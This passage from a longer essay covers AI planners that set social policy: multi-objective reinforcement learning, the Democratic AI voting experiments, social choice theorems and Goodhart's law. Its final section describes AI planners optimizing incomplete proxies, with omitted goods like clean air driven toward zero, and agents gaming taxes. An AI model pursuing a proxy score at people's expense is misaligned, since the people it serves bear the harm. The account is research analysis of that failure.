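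A simpler approach is to train an ordinary planner many times with different weights on the objectives and keep the policies that no other policy dominates. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to build JUSTICE, the climate-policy system from the first section. JUSTICE divides the world into twelve regions. Every year from 2015 to 2300, each region chooses how much to cut its emissions and how much of its output to save. All regions receive the same two rewards. The first is the world's total economic output after subtracting climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and the second is one divided by the rise in global temperature.

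The rewards still contain value judgements when these objectives are kept separate. Under the temperature reward, warming from 1.5 to 2 degrees lowers the reward about three and a half times as much as warming from 3 to 3.5 degrees. Most economic models assume the opposite, that each extra degree does more damage than the last.

Biswas and colleagues want to find equitable policies and measure inequality between regions with the Gini index, but the index is not one of the two rewards. Suppose a policy gave up a little world output to narrow the gap between rich and poor regions and left the temperature unchanged. A policy with more output and the same temperature would dominate it, so the program would discard the more equal policy before anyone could see it. For the search to take equity into account, the designer would have to add it as a third objective.

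### What a weighted sum cannot find

Repeated training with different weights can also miss some policies in the Pareto set. Suppose three policies give two people (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three belong to the Pareto set. Let w be the weight on the first person and 1 − w the weight on the second. The weighted scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, because w and 1 − w cannot both be below one half, so no weighting selects (4, 4).

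The products of the two numbers are 0, 0 and 16, and the minimums are 0, 0 and 4, so maximizing either one selects (4, 4). A weighted sum never selects (4, 4), because weighted sums miss policies that lie in a dent in the Pareto front, below a straight line between two others. A weighted sum would select (6, 6) whenever w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Hayes and colleagues use "convex hull" for the set of policies that a weighted sum can select. A smaller set that still contains a best policy for every weighting is a convex coverage set.

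A designer could train a program directly on the product of people's totals, but ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step, and adding each step's product does not give the product of the totals. If one of two people gets 5 only this year and the other gets 5 only next year, the product is zero in each year, but the product of their two-year totals is 25. The program therefore has to keep track of what each person has already received.

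Another solution is to turn one objective into a limit. If the planner maximizes the first person's outcome and must give the second person at least 4, it chooses (4, 4). It can find other members of the Pareto set, including those in dents, by raising or lowering the limit. *Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem* (2025) describes software that takes this approach without reinforcement learning. The software searches for a reform of tax brackets and benefits that meets income guarantees while losing as little revenue as possible. The government still has to set the guarantees, but "nobody loses more than 2% of their income" is probably easier to debate than a welfare weight.

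### Tossing a coin between policies

If the planner may choose at random, the case for (4, 4) becomes less clear. A fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each person 5 on average, more than the 4 they would get from (4, 4), but one of them always ends up with nothing.

| Policy | Expected sum | Minimum of the expected outcome | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) for certain | 10 | 0 | 0 |
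| Coin toss | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| (4, 4) for certain | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The last two columns show the choice from the first section between averaging before and after applying the welfare function. Researchers call averaging first "scalarised expected returns" and applying the welfare function first "expected scalarised returns". The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but with the minimum it determines whether the coin toss beats (4, 4).

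Coin tosses also partly solve the problem with weighted sums. Hayes and colleagues explain that if the planner may randomize, and the government judges policies by their expected outcomes, the planner needs only mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set. The option (4, 4) is then unnecessary, because the coin toss is better for both people in expectation. But randomizing is sometimes unacceptable. Patients would probably object to doctors who picked their medicine by chance, and people would not want a dam policy with a small probability of flooding a town.

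The economist Peter Diamond used a similar coin toss in 1967 to object to Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. Suppose society considers (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good. Under the independence axiom, a coin toss between them is as good as (10, 0) for certain. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives the second person a fair chance. In the table, the expected sum and the expected minimum are the same for the toss as for (10, 0), and only the minimum of the expected outcome is higher for the toss.

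In 1975 Harsanyi replied that people who make social policy must follow the same rules of rational choice as individuals. He doubted that a coin toss made an outcome fairer. Even if it did, he thought an explicit lottery would be unnecessary, because the lottery of birth had already given everyone an equal chance of being in either position. This fits his impartial observer, who imagines being equally likely to be anyone. But it is a weak answer to someone who misses out on a grant awarded without a lottery and complains that nobody actually gave them a chance.

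A planner that accepts Diamond's position could keep tossing the coin forever. When the coin lands in favour of the first person, the planner is about to give out (10, 0) for certain, and another toss looks better. It can stop only if it takes into account that the second person has already had a chance.

The conflict fades if the same two people face many tosses. If the planner makes a separate toss every year for 100 years, the person who ends up with less will have about 460 on average, compared with 400 if both had received 4 every year. The less lucky person's expected total is higher with the toss from 16 years onwards. It therefore makes sense to score the expected outcome for an annual grant, but the expected score is usually the safer choice for a decision that people face only once, such as where to build a dam.

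### A short list for every power mean

In the first section, the best policy changed with p, the parameter of the power mean that sets how much priority the worse off receive. Kim and colleagues do not choose a single p. They give the decision-maker a portfolio, a short list that contains a nearly optimal policy for each p from minus infinity to 1. A number α sets how close to optimal these policies must be. If α = 0.9, then for each p some policy on the list scores at least 90% of the best available score.

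The three policies from the first section, which gave two people utilities of (4, 36), (12, 20) and (14, 14), show how short such a list can be. A list containing only the middle policy guarantees 80% of the best score at every p. A list of the other two guarantees just under 90%, and a list of all three guarantees 100%.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm builds its list from the low end of the range. It starts at

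p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α)

where N is the number of people or groups. With 12 groups and α = 0.9, this is about −24. At that point the power mean is so close to the minimum that one policy is good enough for every lower p as well.

The next step relies on the fact that a policy's power mean never falls as p rises. Suppose the policy's score at p = −24 is 90% of the best achievable score at p = −2. Between those points, the policy scores at least as high as it does at −24, and the best achievable score is no higher than at −2, so the policy achieves at least 90% of the best score throughout the interval. The algorithm searches for such an upper endpoint by repeatedly halving the interval, finds the best policy there, and continues until it reaches p = 1.

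Kim and colleagues prove that the length of the list grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest and all rewards must be positive. The number of people does not appear in this bound. The best achievable score rises by a factor of at least 1/√α before each new policy joins the list, except perhaps the last, and it can rise by a factor of at most κ in total. With κ = 100 and α = 0.9, the proof allows almost 90 policies, but the lists in the experiments never had more than ten.

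The experiments covered three settings. In a synthetic disaster, a planner shared aid among 12 groups of neighbourhoods. In a healthcare programme run by the Indian charity ARMMAN, the planner decided which of 2,100 women would receive calls from health workers over 12 weeks. In a small grid world, a taxi chose which of four routes to serve. For each list, the table gives the share of the best score it reached at the value of p where it did worst.

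| Setting | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | Longest list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 0.706 | 0.904 | 0.937 | 1.000 (5 policies) |
| Healthcare calls | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 1.000 (7 policies) |
| Taxi routes | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.99 (10 policies) |

In the disaster setting, the best policies for five randomly chosen values of p reached 0.889, and five random policies reached 0.627. The careful search takes more work: it had to find the best policy for some value of p 62 times to produce the five disaster policies and 144 times to produce the ten taxi policies. A quicker version did this only once per policy and still reached 0.921 in the disaster setting and 0.92 in the taxi setting.

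One list, of eight taxi policies, reached 0.87 instead of the guaranteed 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training. The proof also assumes that every reward is positive, but the taxi's rewards include zeros and penalties. In all three settings, "best" means best among existing candidate policies (10,000 in the disaster setting), so a list can reach 1.000 even if a much better policy was never a candidate.

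In the healthcare setting, health workers may want to prioritize older women in one place and women with low incomes in another. A language model turned preferences written in ordinary language into 200 reward functions, and the researchers trained a candidate policy on each. This lets people without programming skills influence the objectives, and the portfolio saves them from comparing 200 policies. But if the language model misinterprets an instruction, the portfolio algorithm can't detect the error.

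### Training with the generalized Gini function

Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also train a range of policies, but they build fairness into each one with a generalized Gini function:

W = Σ ω_i u_(i)

where u_(1) is the lowest score, u_(2) the next lowest, and so on. The weights ω_i are positive, add up to 1 and decrease, so the lowest score counts the most. Sen's version of national income is an example. The AI Economist's product of equality and productivity narrowly fails to qualify because it gives the richest person no weight.

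A generalized Gini function gives the larger weight to whoever has less, so it can select a policy that no fixed weighting can. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it scores the policy (10, 0) at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 and (4, 4) at 4.

Siddique and colleagues start from an existing method called Envelope, in which a single neural network takes the objectives' weights as an input and learns policies for all weightings at once. They replace its weighted sum with the generalized Gini function. A second version also tracks what each objective has already received. In their example, one objective has 10, the other has nothing, and the program can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). Adding (5, 5) scores higher on the new rewards alone, by 5 to 2, but adding (0, 10) scores higher on the totals, because (10, 10) beats (15, 5) by 10 to 7. A third version adds random choice between actions.

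They tested these versions on three simulated problems: protecting both sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resource, and sharing advertising among seven products. Their methods achieved the highest generalized Gini scores in all three, partly because only their methods were trained on that measure. The AI Economist had the same advantage over the Saez tax.

Hypervolume, a more neutral measure, is the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, so it is higher for sets that are both good and varied. The version with random choice had the highest average hypervolume on all three problems. Its lead was large only for resource collection, where it averaged 24.4 compared with 17.5 for Envelope. On the other two problems, the lead was smaller than the variation between training runs.

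Siddique and colleagues claim that a convex coverage set always contains a policy that is best under the generalized Gini function, but this can fail unless the planner can randomize between policies. In the example with (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the set contains only the first two, which each score 2, while (4, 4) scores 4. The proof finds a best policy for each order of the weights separately, but no single policy in the set is best for both orders. If the planner can toss a coin between the first two policies, the expected outcome is (5, 5), which scores 5, and the claim holds. Siddique and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss policies in non-convex parts of the Pareto front.

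The function also works better for comparing people than for comparing dimensions of welfare. Sorting two people by utility makes sense if their utilities are comparable. But if the objectives are income in thousands of pounds and health on a scale from 0 to 10, one number may be lower only because of its unit. Scoring health out of 100 instead could change which objective gets the larger weight.

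### Choosing from the set

*Scalar reward is not enough* set out an early version of this approach in 2021. Peter Vamplew and his co-authors reasoned that engineers are rarely ethicists or lawyers and will not write the right reward at the first attempt. They proposed that a program should learn a set of policies, people or an agreed rule should select one, and an overseer should review the results. If priorities change, the overseer can switch to another policy without retraining. If the review shows that the designers forgot an objective, they add it and train again. Separate scores also help the overseer see whether the program misjudged an effect or traded it off badly. The authors admit that this might not control a system much more intelligent than its overseers.

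Optimizing objectives without merging them gets harder with each objective added. The table below assumes 1,000 policies with random, independent scores. The last column gives the number of training runs needed to try every combination of weights in steps of ten percentage points.

| Objectives | Policies that no other dominates, on average | Combinations of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 11 |
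| 3 | 29 | 66 |
| 5 | 157 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 765 | 92,378 |

Real objectives often rise and fall together, which makes Pareto sets smaller, but a planner that treated the UN group's 31 indicators as separate objectives would still eliminate few policies. Kim and colleagues add that a Pareto set gives the people choosing from it no guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs.

Recent work does more to reduce the amount of training needed than to make choosing among trade-offs easier. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that one language model, with the desired trade-off written in its prompt, reached a Pareto front comparable to that of separate models trained for each preference. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for policies that work across tasks as well as preferences.

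A designer can shorten the list by making an ethical assumption that is weaker than a full set of weights. Hayes and colleagues describe one option, Lorenz dominance, which compares the total for the worst-off person, then for the two worst-off people, and so on. Among (9, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 7), these totals are (1, 10), (4, 10) and (3, 10), so only (6, 4) remains on the list. A program can also ask the user to compare a few policies at a time and estimate the user's preferences from the answers.

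The final choice reveals a weighting, however short the list. Suppose a minister picks (6, 4) from the tax and clinic example, where the alternatives were (7, 2) and (3, 7). If the minister uses a fixed exchange rate, a unit of health must be worth at least half a unit of income, because otherwise (7, 2) would be better, and at most one unit, because otherwise (3, 7) would be. The minister has therefore committed to a range of exchange rates, but only after seeing what each policy would do.

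## Letting the affected people choose the objective

A minister who picks one policy from a Pareto set chooses on behalf of everyone who will live under it. Some researchers would rather let those people choose. They can try out policies and vote on them, and the planner learns to propose policies that win votes. Or they can vote on the welfare function itself, which the planner then maximizes.

### Training a planner to win votes

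In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to divide money among people in an online investment game. Four players play ten rounds. In each round, one "head" player receives 10 coins, and three "tail" players each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Everyone puts some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee divides it among the players.

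The planner competed as referee against three fixed rules. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share of the fund. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, on the view that people are responsible for their choices but not for their starting position. In the invented round below, the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 of theirs, so the fund grows to 27.2.

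| Rule | Head player's payout | Each tail player's payout | Head player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of it back, and real players contributed less and less over the rounds. The libertarian rule makes contributing worthwhile for everyone but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule helps the tail players, but here the head player ends up with less than the 10 coins they could have kept. Even if the head player contributed all 10, everyone would receive only 8.8. If the others contribute everything, the head player gains more from contributing everything than from contributing nothing only if each tail player has more than 5 coins. Real head players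 contributed less under this rule when the others had less.

Training a planner takes far more games than people can play, so Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. They also needed a model of voting. In pilot studies, people's votes depended most on their payout relative to the coins they started with, so each simulated player voted for referee A over referee B with probability

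P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 (r_A − r_B)))

where r_A is the player's payout divided by their starting coins, added up over the ten rounds under A, and r_B is the same figure under B. The planner learned to maximize the votes of these simulated players against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among many fixed rules.

This objective contains implicit welfare weights. An extra coin raises the probability of winning an undecided player's vote five times as much if the player started with 2 coins as if they started with 10. If r_A is already 2 higher than r_B, so that the vote is fairly safe, a further increase in r_A has about a fifth of the effect it would have at a tie. Maximizing votes therefore gives little weight to helping people whose votes are already sure to be won or lost.

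### How people voted

Koster and colleagues then tested the planner on new groups of people. Each group played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a rival rule, and learned how each one worked only by playing. Players voted for the one they wanted to play under again to earn more money. The planner won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

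The preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) lists the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule at each level of inequality, along with the shares that the simulated players gave the planner.

| Head player's coins, each tail player's coins | People's votes for the planner | Simulated votes for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
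| 10, 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 10, 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 10, 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10, 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

Koster and colleagues combine the two most unequal conditions, which gives the planner 47.4% of the votes, and report no reliable difference. But this obscures the planner's fairly poor result where inequality was greatest. That result is also uncertain, because players in the same group share an experience, so their votes are not independent. The simulation missed both this result and the planner's large win under equality, which is a reason to be careful about using simulated voters in place of people. The counts behind the table add up to 951 votes out of 1,768, or 53.8%, so the published 54.5%, which divides by 1,744, is probably slightly too high.

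The planner broadly followed the liberal egalitarian rule, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. This punished free riders, including rich ones, while still rewarding tail players who contributed a large share of their few coins.

Human referees won fewer votes than the planner. Koster and colleagues gave 61 former players up to an hour of training as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In groups where the head player had 10 coins and the three tail players had 4 each, 62.4% of players preferred the planner (63.3% in the preprint). The human referees were less willing than the planner to give the head player a low payout, and they responded less to how much the tail players contributed.

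Koster and colleagues trained a second planner with simulated players that didn't imitate people's contributions. These players were "rational" and adjusted their contributions each round to increase their own return. When starting coins were unequal, this planner neglected the head player and paid mainly the tail players, who had three of the four votes. This failed with real people because the head player quickly stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the tail players. The original planner won 57.2% of the votes against it. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two planners did about equally well.

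The votes may not reflect what players thought was fair. In questions answered after voting, by far the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they expected to be better for them personally. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly, but not entirely, self-interested. They also stress that they are proposing a way to discover policies, and that elected officials should still decide whether to adopt them.

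Largely the same group later removed some of the hand-built parts. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained a planner against copies of itself, without exposing it to the liberal egalitarian rule during training, and learned the voting model from data. After each stage of training, new people played two games under the latest version of the planner and voted for the game they preferred. Because the same planner ran both games, the votes reflected only differences in how the games had gone.

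After seven stages, the planner had learned a policy similar to the original one from about a quarter as many games. It won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from the same laboratory and the same game, so it is not an independent replication. Balaguer and colleagues say their method suits only situations where it is safe to try unfinished policies on people, so few governments could use it for income tax.

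### Voting on the welfare function

In both experiments, people voted on a referee they had experienced, without having to define social welfare. *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the objective itself to a vote. Stephan Zheng and David Parkes, who co-wrote it, had previously worked on the AI Economist, whose designers chose the planner's objective.

Their framework, Social Environment Design, works in rounds. People first report their preferences over a menu of welfare functions, such as the sum, the geometric mean and the minimum of everyone's utilities. A voting rule turns the reports into one function, w. The planner then solves

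maximize w(φ, π) subject to D(φ₀, φ) ≤ δ

where φ is the policy, π is how people respond to it, φ₀ is an initial policy, D measures how far apart two policies are, and δ is the largest distance allowed. People live under the policy for a while, and the next round starts from wherever the economy has ended up.

The distance limit protects people from a sudden change after one vote, but its long-run effect depends on which policy the distance is measured from. Suppose the tax rate starts at 30% and the limit δ is five percentage points. If φ₀ stays at 30%, as the definition of an initial policy suggests, the rate will always stay between 25% and 35%, however people vote. If φ₀ is instead the previous round's policy, ten votes in a row for higher taxes could bring the rate to 80%. A designer should therefore say whether the limit applies to the total change or to the change in each round.

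The planner also optimizes only the current round's objective. If people vote for the sum this year and the minimum next year, the planner has no incentive this year to prepare the economy for next year's objective. Zhang and colleagues leave objectives that span several rounds to future work.

They illustrate the framework with a game in which agents pick apples. If the agents strip an area bare, no apples grow there again, so each agent's interest in picking quickly conflicts with the group's interest in saving some. The planner taxes apples in three brackets and redistributes the revenue equally. Its objective is

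η × (total apples) + (1 − η) × (apples of the agent who has fewest)

Each agent has a fixed level of selfishness between 0 and 1, and η is the average of these levels. Zhang and colleagues drop the distance limit in this example. They released code but no results.

In an invented example, one tax schedule might yield 40 apples in total and leave the poorest agent with 2, while another might yield 30 and leave the poorest with 7. The planner prefers the second schedule only if η is below one third. Selfishness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so in a large population η will nearly always be close to one half. An η of one half still favors the total over the minimum, because giving each of 100 agents one more apple adds 100 to the total and only 1 to the minimum.

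This is also a strange kind of vote, because the formula uses agents' selfishness as a proxy for what they want. More selfish agents are counted as wanting a higher total, but a selfish agent who expects to be the poorest would want the planner to maximize the minimum. The example shows how to connect a population's traits to a planner's objective, but not how to find out which objective people prefer.

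Zhang and colleagues list many other open problems, including how to combine conflicting preferences without overwhelming minorities, how to model people who do not act rationally, who should be accountable for the planner's decisions, whether the rounds would ever converge, and whether the simulation could handle millions of people.

### A cycle among three welfare functions

Combining preferences is hard even with three voters who each know exactly what they want. In this invented example, the planner has three policies, and each of three welfare functions ranks a different one highest.

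| Function that selects the policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 2 | 6 | 38 | 360 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 14 | 14 | 4 | 32 | 784 | 4 |
| Minimum | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 448 | 7 |

Suppose everyone votes for the function that gives them the higher utility. Persons 1 and 3 prefer the sum to the geometric mean. Persons 1 and 2 prefer the geometric mean to the minimum. Persons 2 and 3 prefer the minimum to the sum. Each function loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no majority favourite. If the group votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining function, the remaining function always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the objective.

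Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever voting rule fully escapes this kind of problem. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into one complete and transitive ranking for society, and asked for four things:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
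- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

With at least two people and at least three options, no rule that always produces a transitive ranking meets all four conditions. Majority voting on pairs meets all four, but it can produce a cycle instead of a transitive ranking.

One way out is to give up the first condition and hope that certain combinations of rankings don't occur. The three functions in the table belong to the power-mean family, with p equal to 1, close to 0, and minus infinity. If every voter has a favourite value of p and likes values less the further they are from it in either direction, pairwise majority votes cannot cycle. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite wins. Person 3 breaks this pattern by preferring both ends of the range to the middle. Cycles may be uncommon in practice. Koster and colleagues found none in their tournament of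 fixed rules, although its voters were simulated and all used the same formula.

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect more than rankings. A rule that adds up utilities gives a complete and transitive ranking and has no dictator. It breaks the third condition as Arrow stated it, because its ranking of A and B depends on how much each person gains or loses, as well as on which option they prefer. It meets a weaker version of the condition, under which the ranking may depend on people's utilities from A and B but on nothing else. However, adding up utilities requires someone to be able to compare them between people.

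Richer information helps a group choose between policies, but it helps much less in choosing between welfare functions. If the group settles the vote in the table by adding up utilities, the sum wins with 38. If it looks at the worst-off person instead, the minimum wins with 7, and if it multiplies utilities, the geometric mean wins. Each function wins when it is used to count the votes, so a group that counts with one of them has already chosen its objective.

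### Voting strategically

People may also get a better result by voting against their real preferences. Suppose the group in the table first votes between the sum and the geometric mean, then between the winner and the minimum. If everyone votes honestly, the sum wins the first vote but loses the second, and Person 1 gets 7. If Person 1 votes for the geometric mean in the first round instead, it wins both votes, and Person 1 gets 14. The result then suggests that Person 1 likes the geometric mean best, even though Person 1 would get 30 under the sum.

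Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule doesn't use chance and at least three options can win, then either one voter always decides or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

Koster and colleagues removed the incentive to vote strategically in two ways. Players chose between only two referees, and each referee's chance of running the final rounds equalled its share of the votes, so voting for the less preferred referee could only hurt the voter. This kind of lottery also rewards honest voting when there are three or more options, but a government that used it would sometimes adopt an objective that nearly everyone had voted against.

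Averaging people's answers, as in the apple game, gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people's favourite values of η are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, which average 0.5. The person who wants 0.4 can lower the average to 0.42 by reporting 0. If the planner used the median instead, the result would be 0.4, and nobody could move it closer to their own favourite by exaggerating. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may report untruthfully and leave open whether a planner could give them an incentive to be honest.

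### Majorities against minorities

A policy can win an honest vote and still harm the people who voted against it. If it gives three voters one coin each and takes ten from a fourth, it passes by three votes to one. Koster and colleagues accept that a planner trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They consider the problem less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as they do in real income distributions.

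That is reassuring only about rich minorities. The planner trained on rational players tried to serve the majority at the head player's expense, and it failed because the head player could stop contributing. People who are too ill to work, or who depend on a public service that few others use, have no comparable leverage over a majority that neglects them.

Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as constitutions limit what a legislature can do. This would probably work, but the protections would have to come from somewhere other than the majority's vote. Zhang and colleagues point out that their framework does not require majority rule. Voting on welfare functions also gives minorities some protection, because the sum, the geometric mean and the minimum do not depend on which person gets which outcome. A majority choosing among them cannot single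 out a group to lose, though it can still choose a function under which some people do very badly, as Person 2 does under the sum.

Some affected people cannot vote. The climate simulation JUSTICE runs to 2300, and most of the people who would live with its policies have not been born. Somebody else has to represent them, and a vote among the living does not settle how much the interests of the unborn should count.

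### What people choose in experiments

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Cheryl Eavey ran experiments on the question in the 1980s. Groups of students discussed several principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one before learning what income each would receive. Most groups chose to maximize average income subject to a guaranteed minimum. Very few chose Rawls's principle of making the lowest income as high as possible. The students apparently wanted protection against the worst outcomes but would not give up everything else for it.

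In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group in a harvesting game. The assistant could either maximize the group's total harvest or give priority to the worst-off member. People who did not know their own position in the group chose to help the worst off more often than people who did. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views explained the difference well. Those who did not know their position were also more likely to give fairness as their reason and to stand by their choice after learning how it affected them.

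These results conflict less than they seem to. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, leaving out the compromise that most of the students had preferred. They mainly compared people who knew their position with people who did not, and found that hiding people's positions makes them more favourable to the worst off. This does not show that people would always maximize the minimum. The same population can therefore give a designer different answers depending on whether people vote before or after they know what they stand to gain.

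People also care about how inequality came about. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, let Americans and Norwegians redistribute earnings between two other people. In both countries, participants accepted more inequality when it reflected performance than when it reflected luck. This fits the popularity of the liberal egalitarian rule, which compensates players for a bad start but not for contributing little. None of the three welfare functions on Zhang and colleagues' menu can distinguish luck from performance if their only input is a list of utilities. Americans also accepted more inequality overall than Norwegians did, so a vote in one country is weak evidence about what another would choose.

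A more recent experiment suggests people may prefer a rule they can understand. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to maximize the total that players kept, without using votes. The planner hands out resources from a shared pool of up to 200 units. Players return as much as they like, and whatever they return grows by 40%. In the first test with people, this planner produced about 150% more than the best of three fixed rules and distributed it more equally.

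The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner. It divides a share (R/200)^22 of the pool equally, where R is the current size of the pool, and divides the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. The equal share is 100% when the pool is full, about 32% at 190 units and 10% at 180. A retrained planner led to a higher total than this rule but a less equal distribution. Players nonetheless rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more eager to play under it again.

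The preference for the simple rule may not mean that people would reject total income as an objective, because players received different information about the two systems. Those under the simple rule received an explanation of how it worked, while those under the planner learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The explanation, the greater equality under the simple rule, or both could account for the preference.

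A vote can also measure preferences only among the options offered. Most of Frohlich's groups chose a high average with a guaranteed minimum, but this principle is not among the three examples that Zhang and colleagues give. Their framework allows custom functions, so a designer could add this one, but only if someone thinks of it before the vote.

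## What happens when an incomplete measure is optimized

A welfare function can also leave something out because nobody thought of it or knows how to measure it. Defenders of a single function see this as a flaw in the particular function, not in the use of a single one. If a planner that maximizes total income wears people out, they say, the designer should have counted leisure. Critics reply that every measure omits something, and that a powerful optimizer can turn a small omission into a large harm. Both sides can agree about why a particular planner failed and still disagree about whether designers can find the omissions before the harm gets serious.

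### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone uses them for control (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). A later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen.

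In the mildest failure, called regressional, a planner that picks the policy with the best score also tends to pick one whose score contains an error in its favor. Suppose a planner tries 100 tax schedules in a noisy simulation, where the true effects and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner will appear to beat a typical schedule by about 3.5 points but will actually beat it by about 1.8. The planner overestimates the gain, but the schedule it picks is still a good choice.

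Extremal failures are more serious. They occur when optimization pushes the economy outside the range in which the proxy worked. Suppose everyone earns the same hourly wage, and a person who works h hours a week has well-being of 40 ln h − h. Well-being is 99.8 at 20 hours and 107.6 at 40, so in a country where people work between 20 and 40 hours, people with higher incomes have higher well-being. A planner that maximizes total income and ignores hours will have people work 80 hours, which lowers well-being to 95.3.

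In a causal failure, the planner's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, 10 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed, and the planner moves 4 of them onto a training scheme that takes them out of the labour force statistics. Measured unemployment falls from 10% to 6.25% (6 out of 96), although nobody has found a job.

If job centres did the same thing to earn a bonus, the failure would be adversarial, because people with their own goals would break the link. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes how the government in Hanoi under French rule paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The tax gaming in the AI Economist was a milder example.

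### A theorem about omitted dimensions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission must eventually do harm. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- People's welfare rises with every dimension they care about.
- Resources are scarce, and more of any dimension always uses some of them up.
- The planner's score rises with each dimension it includes, but it leaves out at least one.
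- The planner keeps going until its score gets as close as possible to the maximum.

For example, a planner might divide 12 units of resources among food (x₁), housing (x₂) and clean air (x₃). True welfare is ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃, which is highest when each gets 4 units. The planner's score is only ln x₁ + ln x₂.

| Food, housing, clean air | Planner's score | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
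| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

If the planner starts from the top row, it raises welfare at first because society had too little food and housing. After the second row, welfare falls but the planner's score keeps rising. Between the fourth row and the last, the score rises by 0.17 while welfare falls by 4.4. As clean air approaches zero, welfare falls without limit.

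Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the planner settles on a final state, every omitted dimension will be at its minimum. For example, if the measure counts food but omits clean air, a planner with any clean air left to give up could trade a little of it for more food and raise its score, so that state would not be final.

This might not matter much if the minimum were tolerable. The main theorem gives the exact condition under which the loss has no limit, so that the planner eventually pushes society below any given level of welfare, however low, provided that the omitted dimension can fall far enough. The condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. This is usually true if each dimension matters less, relative to its cost, the more of it people have.

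The proof starts with all possible divisions of resources that give welfare of at least 3. One of these gives the planner the highest score in the group. From there, the planner can raise its score further by trading a little clean air for food. The new division must have welfare below 3, because the planner already had the highest score available at 3 or above. A planner that maximizes its score therefore ends up below 3, and the same argument works for any other level.

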